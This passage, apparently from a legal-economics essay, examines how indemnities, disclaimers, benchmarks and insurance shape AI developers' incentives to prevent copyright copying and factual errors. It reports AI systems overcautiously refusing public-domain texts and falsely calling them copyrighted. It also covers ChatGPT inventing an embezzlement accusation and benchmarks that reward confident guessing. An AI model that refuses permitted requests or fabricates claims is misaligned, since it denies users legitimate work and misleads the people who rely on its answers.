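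Under that rule, a provider could reduce its payouts by cleaning its data but could not escape them by blaming the customer. But the rule depends on differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single item can influence the model, and on a dataset without repeated copies of the same work. Both are hard to achieve. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* says that tools for identifying copyright-free material in web data are limited, so even a developer with a strong incentive may struggle to clean its data cheaply.

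Indemnities may lead some customers to check a model's output more. De Chiara and colleagues find that an expert with a lot of reputation at stake may check more when the developer is liable. If the AI is not very accurate, an expert who bears the whole loss will ignore it and choose the safe option. If the loss is covered, the expert will use the AI and check its output. Similarly, a design studio might avoid generated images entirely if it had to pay for infringement. With an indemnity, it might use them but search for similar pictures before publishing, because a public accusation of copying would still hurt its reputation.

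### Fewer infringing outputs or cheaper lawsuits

A developer can reduce the cost of its indemnity without making its model infringe less. The yearly cost is roughly

number of infringing outputs × chance of a covered claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose a model produces 1,000 infringing outputs a year, one in 100 leads to a covered claim, and each claim costs $200,000. The indemnity then costs $2 million a year. A $600,000 filter would halve the number of infringing outputs. A $400,000 legal campaign would win a ruling that halves the cost of each claim.

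| What the developer does | Spending | Remaining claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Filter only | $600,000 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| Legal campaign only | $400,000 | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Both | $1 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

The filter would be worth building if it were the only option. Once the developer has won the ruling, though, the filter would save only $500,000, which is less than it costs. The filter would prevent 500 infringements a year, mostly of works whose owners would never have sued, while the ruling would prevent none.

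For the same reason, a developer that does build filters gains most by protecting the owners who are most likely to sue. Blocking a film studio's characters saves it more than blocking the work of an illustrator who cannot afford a lawyer. The Financial Times article reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were adding filters to their tools around the time they offered indemnities. This is consistent with the commitment argument, but lawsuits against the developers themselves also gave them a reason to build filters.

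### What copyright cover does for accuracy

Even if indemnities reduce copying, they might make models less accurate by diverting developers' effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine this problem for workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, fear that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry might skimp on attention to detail, which is harder to measure.

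Take one task the employer can measure and one it can't, and a worker who does some of both without extra pay. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward for each unit of effort on the measured task is

a = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The reward should be lower than B₁, possibly zero, if both tasks draw on the worker's limited attention (C₁₂ is positive), and higher than B₁ if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

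Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employees and contractors, so applying their argument to AI contracts is an inference. Avoiding copyright claims would be the measured task, because a developer that offers an indemnity has to pay for them. Making the model accurate would be the unmeasured task, because customers bear the losses from errors and often never trace them to the model. The comparison is imperfect because the developer chose to offer the indemnity, and no employer sets its reward.

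Suppose a developer can spend $1 on engineering to avoid either $3 of copyright claims that it has agreed to pay or $5 of customer losses from inaccurate output, for which it has disclaimed liability. Spending the dollar on accuracy does more good, but the developer saves the full $3 on claims and gains from accuracy only if customers pay more or buy more in response. If a share r of the customers' savings becomes profit for the developer, it earns $5r by improving accuracy. It prefers accuracy only when r exceeds 60 percent, because $5r is then more than $3.

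| Share of customers' savings that returns as profit | Net gain from $1 spent on copyright | Net gain from $1 spent on accuracy | Choice if it can afford only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.00 | −$0.50 | Copyright |
| 30% | $2.00 | $0.50 | Copyright |
| 60% | $2.00 | $2.00 | Either |
| 80% | $2.00 | $3.00 | Accuracy |

Without the indemnity, customers would bear both losses. If the developer received the same share r of each saving, it would always choose accuracy over copyright, because $5r is more than $3r. The indemnity reverses that choice whenever r is below 60 percent. In the earlier example based on Tsoy's model, the developer received half of what deployers saved, so with the indemnity it would spend a limited budget on copyright.

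The indemnity harms accuracy only if the developer's budget is limited. A developer that can raise money for any profitable project works on both copyright and accuracy once r exceeds 20 percent, so the indemnity does not reduce its work on accuracy. Even a developer with a limited budget runs out of easy copyright fixes. At r = 30 percent, it switches to accuracy as soon as the next dollar spent on copyright would avoid less than $1.50 of claims. But the developer may be short of experienced researchers or computing power rather than money, and even a rich company cannot always get those quickly.

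Some copyright safeguards have directly made models less truthful. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) tested whether language models would reproduce protected and public-domain texts. GPT-3.5 failed to refuse requests for protected texts only 1 percent of the time, but it wrongly refused requests for public-domain texts 35 to 91 percent of the time. GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book and then claimed that the book was still under copyright. Llama 2 often made text up. These models are old, and the made-up text may have had other causes, but the false copyright claims came from the kind of safeguard that an indemnity encourages.

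Other work to reduce copying could also make models more reliable. Removing duplicates from training data reduces copying, and developers might remove unreliable pages at the same time. Showing an answer's sources helps customers avoid copied text and check facts, and OpenAI's indemnity already requires customers not to disable its citation features. If more copyright work were like this, the indemnity would also improve accuracy.

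Developers can also reduce the conflict by assigning the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks do not distract workers from the others. A developer could do this with separate copyright and accuracy teams, although they would still compete for the same money and computers.

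### Why developers cover copyright and not accuracy

One explanation is that a developer can defend copyright claims centrally. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) says that legal exposure depends mainly on whether the law permits the training and whether an output copies protected expression. Many cases raise the same training question, and the developer holds the evidence about its own data. A dispute over a wrong answer depends more on what the customer asked, whether it checked the answer and how it used it. But a developer could also defend defamation claims over false outputs centrally, and the standard indemnities do not cover those claims.

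Customers' fear of lawsuits better explains why developers chose to cover copyright. "People needed those assurances to buy", an intellectual property lawyer told the Financial Times. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called the indemnities "quite a smart bit of business" because customers could stop worrying. Authors and artists were suing AI companies when the indemnities appeared, and no comparable wave of lawsuits over wrong answers made customers demand cover for them. If customers underestimated the risk of wrong answers, they would not have paid the full cost of covering it. Customer demand would also explain why developers promised copyright cover to businesses, whose lawyers read contracts, but mostly not to the public.

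Copyright losses may also be easier to limit. US law sets a maximum for statutory damages per work, whereas a customer can lose any amount from a false answer. But the large developers promised uncapped copyright cover, and they could have offered capped cover for errors. Insurers already offer capped cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) found that several products expressly covered both copyright claims and errors, and that hallucination had the broadest insurance response of any AI risk it examined.

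Developers have good reason to be cautious about covering accuracy, because one faulty update could harm all of a developer's customers at once, whereas an insurer can spread its risk over many models. This does not fully explain why developers treat accuracy and copyright differently, since a single court ruling could also expose many customers to copyright claims at once. Grossman observed that sellers leave many insurable risks to others. For instance, people buy theft insurance, but usually not from the company that sold them their burglar alarm.

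After customer demand, the developer's stake in copyright law is probably the strongest explanation for the indemnities. When they appeared, OpenAI and Meta were already defending suits over their training data. A badly argued case against a small customer could produce a ruling that damaged the developer's whole business. An indemnity lets the developer run the defence in such a case. The legal questions are still important. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a June 2025 ruling in California that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and notes that courts have been less forgiving about how companies obtained their copies.

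A developer has little to gain from offering to pay for wrong answers. Someone who publishes an infringing picture is liable even if the copying was accidental, so a copyright indemnity determines who pays for a liability that already exists. Many customers who lose money on a false answer have no claim against anyone, and an accuracy warranty would give them one. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, warns that developers might be liable for negligently releasing products with known faults, but it describes this area of law as less explored.

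Accuracy is also harder to define. *Hallucination-Free?* found that legal AI companies claimed their tools would "avoid" or eliminate hallucinations, but used the word "hallucination" inconsistently and in ways their customers might not expect. Grossman's argument requires an event that both sides can recognise afterwards, such as a lawsuit, but whether a summary was misleading is often a matter of opinion. Customers' care also usually matters more for accuracy than for copyright, and full cover would encourage them to stop checking.

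These objections are much weaker for some kinds of error. Wehrt observes that makers of household goods often give longer warranties on parts deep inside the product, which the buyer cannot damage. Similarly, the customer does nothing to cause a legal research tool to invent a court case, and anyone can check afterwards whether the case exists. A developer could promise that every case its tool cites is real and pay a fixed sum for each one that isn't. This would give the developer a direct reason to check citations without requiring it to insure customers against every bad decision they make.

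## Whether customers and insurers reward reliable models

Defenders of disclaimers assume that customers react to errors. For that to happen, customers have to know roughly how often a model is wrong and who bears the loss, and then pay less for a worse model or stop using it. Insurers could add to the pressure on developers by charging lower premiums to businesses that use more accurate models.

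### Who reads the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else, which scholars call the informed-minority argument. A seller that cannot tell which customers read its terms has to offer everyone the same ones. If enough customers read the terms and refuse bad ones, the seller loses more by driving them away than it would spend on better terms. Priest relied on this argument in his theory of warranties, according to Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen's 2009 working paper.

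In one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, the market works well if a third of buyers are informed. Two in 1,000 is far too few for that. Suppose a developer earns $100 from each of 1,000 customers, two of whom read the terms. Promising to pay for errors would cost it $50 per customer, or $50,000 in total. If it doesn't make the promise and both readers leave, it loses $200. The other 998 customers would not pay extra for a clause they had never seen. About half of the customers would have to read the terms before the promise paid for itself.

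Bakos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a real term, a promise of maintenance and support. They found that a software company would do better to lose every shopper who reads its terms than to offer that promise, and that this would probably remain true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers. They add that the result does not prove the terms are bad for buyers, because a seller may also worry about its reputation. Shoppers were more likely to open the agreements of small companies and makers of free software, perhaps because they trusted well-known companies. If chatbot users behave the same way, they are least likely to open the terms of the largest developers.

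The study covers only retail shoppers and predates chatbots, though Newman and Sawicki cite it to support their statement that very few users read the terms of generative AI products. A bank's lawyers do read contracts, but the informed-minority argument works only if a seller cannot separate such customers from the rest. Developers sell to large businesses, small businesses and the public under different contracts, so the lawyers' care does little for anyone else's terms.

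*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that a seller could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if it showed the term in a warning box with a standard border supplied by the government. An AI developer's accuracy disclaimer might not need the box, because on-screen warnings already lead users to expect errors. A $100 liability cap or a duty for users to pay the developer's legal costs would be more likely to need it, because these terms would surprise many more people.

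Customers who have not read the contract can still cancel after a bad answer. Before that, however, those who wrongly assume that the developer would pay for a mistake see less reason to ask how often the model makes one.

### What published error rates tell a buyer

Developers publish some of this information in system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. In June 2026, Anthropic described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A month later, it reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic gave more detail in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, reporting that when the model has to answer factual questions from memory, it declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

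Scheffman and Appelbaum's theory, in which sellers cannot profit from telling the truth about reliability, would not predict such admissions. But these comparisons are with Anthropic's earlier models, so they are more useful for deciding whether to upgrade than for choosing a developer.

Error rates also depend on what the developer counts. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, as reported by Aigazine, were 0.8 percent for incorrect claims and 5.8 percent for responses with at least one major error. A business that acts on whole reports needs the second figure. Both figures can be true because a response contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims would contain an error about 6 percent of the time.

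Independent tests make it easier to compare developers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests each model on 3,000 questions in subjects such as law, health, business and software, without tools such as web search.

| Figure | What it measures | Best model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers as a share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
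| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right | Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% |
| Net score | Right answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79 and a net score of 67, which means it gave a wrong answer to about 12 questions in 100 and declined, or answered only in part, about 9. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half, compared with 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

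Which of the two is more reliable depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer saves a customer $10 and nobody checks the answers. The next table shows the gain or loss per 100 questions. It assumes that Gemini 4 Carbon gets 30 right, which is a deliberately low guess.

| Cost of one wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $670 gain | $272 gain |
| $90 | $290 loss | $48 gain |

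A customer with low stakes should buy the model that answers more questions correctly, but if errors would be serious, it should prefer one that declines questions it can't answer correctly. The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide because a model can have a very low rate by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent.

### Whether general tests predict errors in a particular job

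The test is consistent for the kind of question it contains. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. A model trained on the public questions would probably have scored higher on them than on the private ones.

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the practical details of voting before the US midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web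 version.

An earlier edition of the AA-Omniscience results, which Artificial Analysis published after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, gave that model a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a net score of 43. Someone who used those scores to pick a chatbot for a voter helpline would have expected the two companies' models to do equally well, but the voting test found that Claude was wrong about three times as often as ChatGPT. The two tests may have used different versions of each model, and because voting rules change often, looking up the current rule probably matters more than remembering facts. This one comparison cannot show how often general scores are misleading. Artificial Analysis advises choosing models by use case when knowledge matters.

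OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The statement is about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but it applies just as well to accuracy.

Specialised tests help buyers in some fields. Artificial Analysis and Harvey, a legal AI company, test models on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and check each document against its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm can learn more from this test than from a quiz, but the furniture maker will not find a published test of claims about timber yards.

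A deployer could run its own test, but a useful one takes many questions. Suppose it tries two models on 300 questions, and one model errs 1 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. It should expect three errors from the better model and six from the worse, but by chance the worse model will do at least as well about one time in five. With 1,000 questions, this happens about one time in 25. At $3 to check each answer, the larger test of both models costs $6,000, and the deployer has to repeat it when a developer releases a new version. A bank can easily afford this, but most small customers will rely on scores on general tests, a developer's reputation or their own memory of past mistakes.

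### Leaderboards that reward guessing

General scores therefore influence many buyers, which gives developers a reason to raise them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scores encourage models to make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

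Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A model with only a 10 percent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and it loses nothing if the guess is wrong. Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)·L

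If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores zero, the model should answer only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L). It should be more than 50 percent sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 90 percent sure if the penalty is nine. With no penalty, it should always guess. Ordinary benchmarks have no penalty, so they give a developer the same incentive as a contract under which it pays nothing for errors, though the reward is a place on a leaderboard.

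In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, was slightly lower.

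They also tested whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it declined to answer. The net scores below subtract one point for each wrong answer, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy without safeguard | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score without safeguard | Net score with safeguard |
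|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The safeguard improved all four net scores but lowered all four accuracy scores. A developer that adopted it would have scored lower on any leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. With the penalty stated, the safeguard raised every model's score. This held even with no penalty, where the researchers used a version of the safeguard that picked the better of the two answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better to decline every question. The researchers acknowledge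 that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

Some scoring has changed since 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations into one index out of 100. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15 points, of which 10 depend on accuracy and 5 on a low hallucination rate. To illustrate the effect, suppose a model can answer 700 of 1,000 questions without guessing and has a 30 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

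| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 790 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 210 |
| Index points if all 15 depended on accuracy | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| Index points under the actual weights | 12.0 | 7.9 |

Five points are enough to reverse the incentive on this test, but they affect only a small part of the index. Most of the other evaluations grade each task as passed or failed, or compare one model's work with another's, and give no separate credit for admitting doubt.

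### Why errors are falling anyway

The two editions of AA-Omniscience results suggest rapid improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67 percent of the questions right and, by the same subtraction, about 24 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79 percent right and 12 percent wrong. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions in October, so the two editions may use different questions, but a harder second set would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

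Fable 5.2's rate of wrong answers was half that of Fable 5.1, a fall of twelve percentage points, even though the developer disclaims accuracy, so something other than contractual liability must be driving the work. The reasons for the fall also give a clue about what the market rewards. When Fable 5.1 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 73 percent of the time and declined to answer the rest. If Fable 5.2 had known more but declined at the same rate, it would have got about 15 percent of all questions wrong. Roughly nine of the twelve points therefore came from knowing more, and three from declining to answer a larger share of the questions it did not know.

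Developers would teach their models more facts in any case, because knowledge helps sell a model for almost every purpose. Declining to answer makes a model look less capable to casual users and mostly benefits customers for whom errors are expensive. Market pressure may therefore reduce errors from ignorance more effectively than errors from overconfidence. Anthropic's September system card fits this pattern, since Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor. But we can't tell from that card or the test results how much of this is due to customers and how much to researchers who want their models to be right.

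### What large customers negotiate

A business that cares about accuracy could ask for a promise of it in its contract. But two lawyers at the firm Goodwin, writing for the privacy association IAPP about two years after ChatGPT's launch, say that only the largest customers negotiate. Individuals and small businesses get standard terms, and larger companies can buy enterprise versions. Customers usually pay more for more protection, which can include a higher liability cap.

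The Goodwin lawyers also list what customers request in AI addenda, which are attached to ordinary supply contracts. Customers ask vendors to promise that a system is fit for its purpose and materially free of defects, and to report any problem that affects its reliability. They may also get a model card, a summary of how the model performed in tests.

A vendor that promises a system is "materially free of defects" can still argue that occasional hallucinations are not defects, because every language model produces them. A customer that wants protection needs a numerical limit in the contract, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed set of its own questions.

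In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry reports similar advice from Mark Khater, who heads a centre for strategy and performance at the University of Cambridge. Khater recommends an accuracy warranty written for the particular use, a promise to pay part of the losses from serious errors in high-stakes work, and a duty to disclose known faults. According to Barry, large financial institutions have the bargaining power to demand all three, but most do not use it.

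This is a trade journalist's report rather than a survey of signed contracts, which are usually confidential. If it is right, defenders of disclaimers can argue that even the best-informed buyers do not think an accuracy warranty is worth its price. Critics can answer that these buyers are less informed than they seem. In the same article, Kevin Williams, who runs an AI advisory company, says that businesses give chatbots to hundreds of employees after investigating them about as much as they would a newsletter subscription.

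The use-specific warranty that Khater suggests would also overcome one of the better objections to liability, that a developer cannot know whether an answer will be used in a novel or a clinic. The parties would agree on the use and the likely harm before setting the price. Writing and testing such a warranty costs about the same for a small contract as for a large one, so it makes sense mainly for large customers.

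### Charging only for successful results

A seller can also tie its price to performance. Suppose a company sells a customer-service agent and charges only for the questions the agent resolves, at $1 each. If a wrong answer means no fee, the seller has a direct reason to reduce errors, and the customer does not have to prove any loss.

The incentive is limited because the fee works like a very low liability cap: the seller loses $1 whether the mistake costs the customer $2 or $200. The incentive also depends on how the contract defines a resolved question. If it counts every question where the person did not write back, a confident false answer can earn the same dollar as a true one, while the seller earns nothing when its agent passes a hard question to a human. The seller then has the same reason to encourage guessing as a developer competing on an accuracy leaderboard.

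A stronger contract would make the seller pay for errors as well as lose the fee. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a seller that earns $1 for a right answer would have to pay $9 for a wrong one to have an incentive to make its agent answer only when more than 90 percent sure. Such a contract is a performance guarantee, and the seller would need to price it for the customer's particular questions.

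### How insurers treat AI errors

Most businesses that harm outsiders expect an insurer to pay. A commercial general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. It would ordinarily cover the timber yard's lawsuit, but not the furniture maker's $10,000 loss on wood. Until recently, such policies did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, says that cyber policies and policies for professional errors in technology services could also cover AI losses, although the lack of explicit wording left room for dispute.

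Insurers are now excluding AI more often than covering it. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the US insurance industry uses, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One of the exclusions applies to all three kinds of harm that the general liability policy covers.

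The exclusions are optional for insurers, as Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes. A lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use three of the forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). At least six large insurers had also filed their own exclusions by April, according to *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026).

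Some insurers' AI exclusions are very broad. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote an exclusion for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the insured business. Read literally, it could exclude a claim over a faulty building just because the architect had used a chatbot to edit an email.

These exclusions apply however accurate the model is, so a deployer cannot keep its cover by choosing a more accurate one. But the Intelligence Council reports that two agencies underwriting through Lloyd's of London separately sell cover for the AI risks that other insurers have dropped.

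Losing insurance can make a deployer care more about accuracy. Suppose a deployer's expected claims are $20,000 a year with one model and $10,000 with a better one. Half of deployers use each model, and insurers add 50 percent to expected claims to cover their costs and profit.

| | Deployer's yearly cost, worse model | Deployer's yearly cost, better model | What the better model saves |
|---|---|---|---|
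| No insurance | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurance with one premium for everyone | $22,500 | $22,500 | $0 |
| Insurance priced by model | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The old silent policies resembled the middle row, because insurers that had not thought about AI could hardly set premiums by error rate. An exclusion moves the deployer to the top row, where it has a reason to pay for the better model if it has enough money to be worth suing. Insurance priced by model rewards reliability most and ensures that victims get paid.

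To reach the bottom row, an insurer has to find out which model a business uses and how often it errs in that business's work. The voting test suggests that a general score would not be enough, so the insurer would have to test the deployer's actual product and repeat the test when the model changed. This would be expensive for one small policy but cheaper per customer if many insured businesses did the same kind of work. In that case, the insurer would also know more about error rates than most of its customers.

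### Whether premiums reach the developer

The deployer pays the insurance premium, so even a well-designed premium affects the developer only through the price the deployer negotiates or the model it chooses. In the example, the deployer would pay up to $15,000 a year more for the better model, and the developer would earn part of that, perhaps half if the two have equal bargaining power. A deployer that buys from a public price list cannot offer more for accuracy, but it can switch to a rival developer whose model brings a lower premium.

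After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. A property insurer that pays for a house fire, for example, may sue the maker of a faulty heater. But the insurer gets only the rights that its customer had, and AI customers have given up most of theirs by contract. If an insurer paid a $300,000 claim for a deployer that had spent $30,000 with OpenAI in the past year, OpenAI's accuracy disclaimer would still apply, and any recovery would be capped at $30,000. Where those terms are enforceable, the deployer and its insurer bear most of the cost.

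Khater told Barry that he expects insurers to require evidence that buyers and AI providers share the risk, and that a provider which refused would leave its customers unable to get adequate cover. That would give developers a commercial reason to soften their disclaimers, since an uninsurable product is hard to sell to a hospital or a bank. The 2026 exclusions already put some of this pressure on deployers, but an insurer that refuses to cover AI has no reason to care about the developer's contract. Only insurers that sell AI cover gain from a developer's promise to pay, because it lets them recover part of each claim.

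## Whether disclaimers hold up in court and under new laws

A disclaimer weakens a developer's reason to prevent errors only to the extent that it removes liability. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce disclaimers, legislatures can ban them, and people who never agreed to one can sue regardless.

A disclaimer in the terms of service binds the customer, so it can end the furniture maker's $10,000 claim even if nobody at the company read it. It does not bind the timber yard. Newman and Sawicki cite a 2006 article by the law professor Mark Lemley, which reported that every court to consider the matter had enforced terms that users accepted by clicking "I agree".

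An on-screen warning does not take away anyone's rights, but it can be used as evidence. In a defamation case, it may be evidence that readers did not take an answer as fact. In a negligence case, it may be evidence that the developer took some care or that the customer should have checked the answer. A warning can therefore weaken the timber yard's case even though the yard never saw it.

Four disputes show how courts have dealt with these questions so far.

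| Dispute | Who complained | Stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A radio host | Georgia trial court ruled before trial, May 2025 | OpenAI won |
| Google's AI Overviews | Two publishing companies | Munich court issued a preliminary injunction, May 2026 | The publishers mostly won |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | A political activist | Delaware court let the case continue, July 2026 | No decision on the facts |
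| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | An airline passenger | Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled, February 2024 | The passenger won |

### A false accusation that its only reader did not believe

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages that Riehl pasted in. He then gave it a link to the full complaint. ChatGPT at first responded that it could not open the link, but after more attempts it produced a summary, in which it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. ChatGPT had made this up, and Riehl worked that out within an hour and a half.

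Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on three grounds. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. The judge found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT produced false information, OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, and he had just received a reply from ChatGPT saying that it could not read the document.

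Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output. The judge treated the warnings as further evidence of care. She rejected Walters's argument that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would hallucinate, because that rule would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also admitted that the false summary had caused him no loss.

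*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the ruling encourages developers both to warn users and to reduce errors. But a developer that had warned Riehl just as often and done nothing about accuracy could also have won on the first ground. Warnings cost almost nothing and better training can cost millions, so a developer that cared only about lawsuits would start with warnings.

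The finding on fault rewards work on accuracy, though perhaps not very much. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard by which courts would judge it. A smaller developer may find the same standard hard to meet. The post adds that if warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such claims.

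It is too early to conclude that disclaimers are enough to protect developers. The ruling for OpenAI came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts. The facts were also unusually good for OpenAI, because the only reader was sceptical and no harm resulted. The media law blog Inforrm suggests that warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI and stop checking its answers.

If readers trust a model more as it becomes more accurate, improving accuracy could increase the developer's legal risk for a time. Suppose a model makes 1,000 false statements about people and readers believe 20 percent of them, or 200. The developer then halves the number of false statements to 500, but readers now believe 60 percent of them, or 300. The more accurate model does more damage to reputations, and a court would have less reason to think that readers took the warnings seriously.

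### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's model writes above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an overview stating that the shop was known for dubious business practices. Google's search box had suggested adding the word. The overview also listed typical signs of the supposed scam and gave advice to victims.

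The model had confused the publisher with other companies. According to the judgment of Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026), the first source the overview cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and an affiliated company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

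German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment here. The Munich court refused because the model had weighed the sources, written its own text and made claims that none of the sources contained. It therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), a post on an Oxford University law blog, describes the falsehood itself as "ordinary enough" and this theory of liability as unusual.

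Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted that users could check, but held that this did not excuse a false statement. German courts already treat newspaper headlines, which many people read without opening the paper, the same way. The judges also noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

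A clear warning inside the overview might have helped Google a little, given the court's remark about the missing hint, but the rest of the court's reasoning suggests that a warning would not have been enough. The Georgia judge asked what one well-informed journalist had believed, whereas the Munich judges considered ordinary users who read an answer and move on.

The court also required Google to prove the most damaging factual claims. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the judges said anonymous reviews did not prove the claims. They rejected the publishers' complaint about a supposed link to a debt collector because working with one is not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that the claim was false.

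The publishers asked for an injunction rather than damages, so the first false overview cost Google little beyond legal fees. Repeating the claims could cost up to €250,000 per violation. Google said the danger had passed because its overviews had changed. The court disagreed because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the claims.

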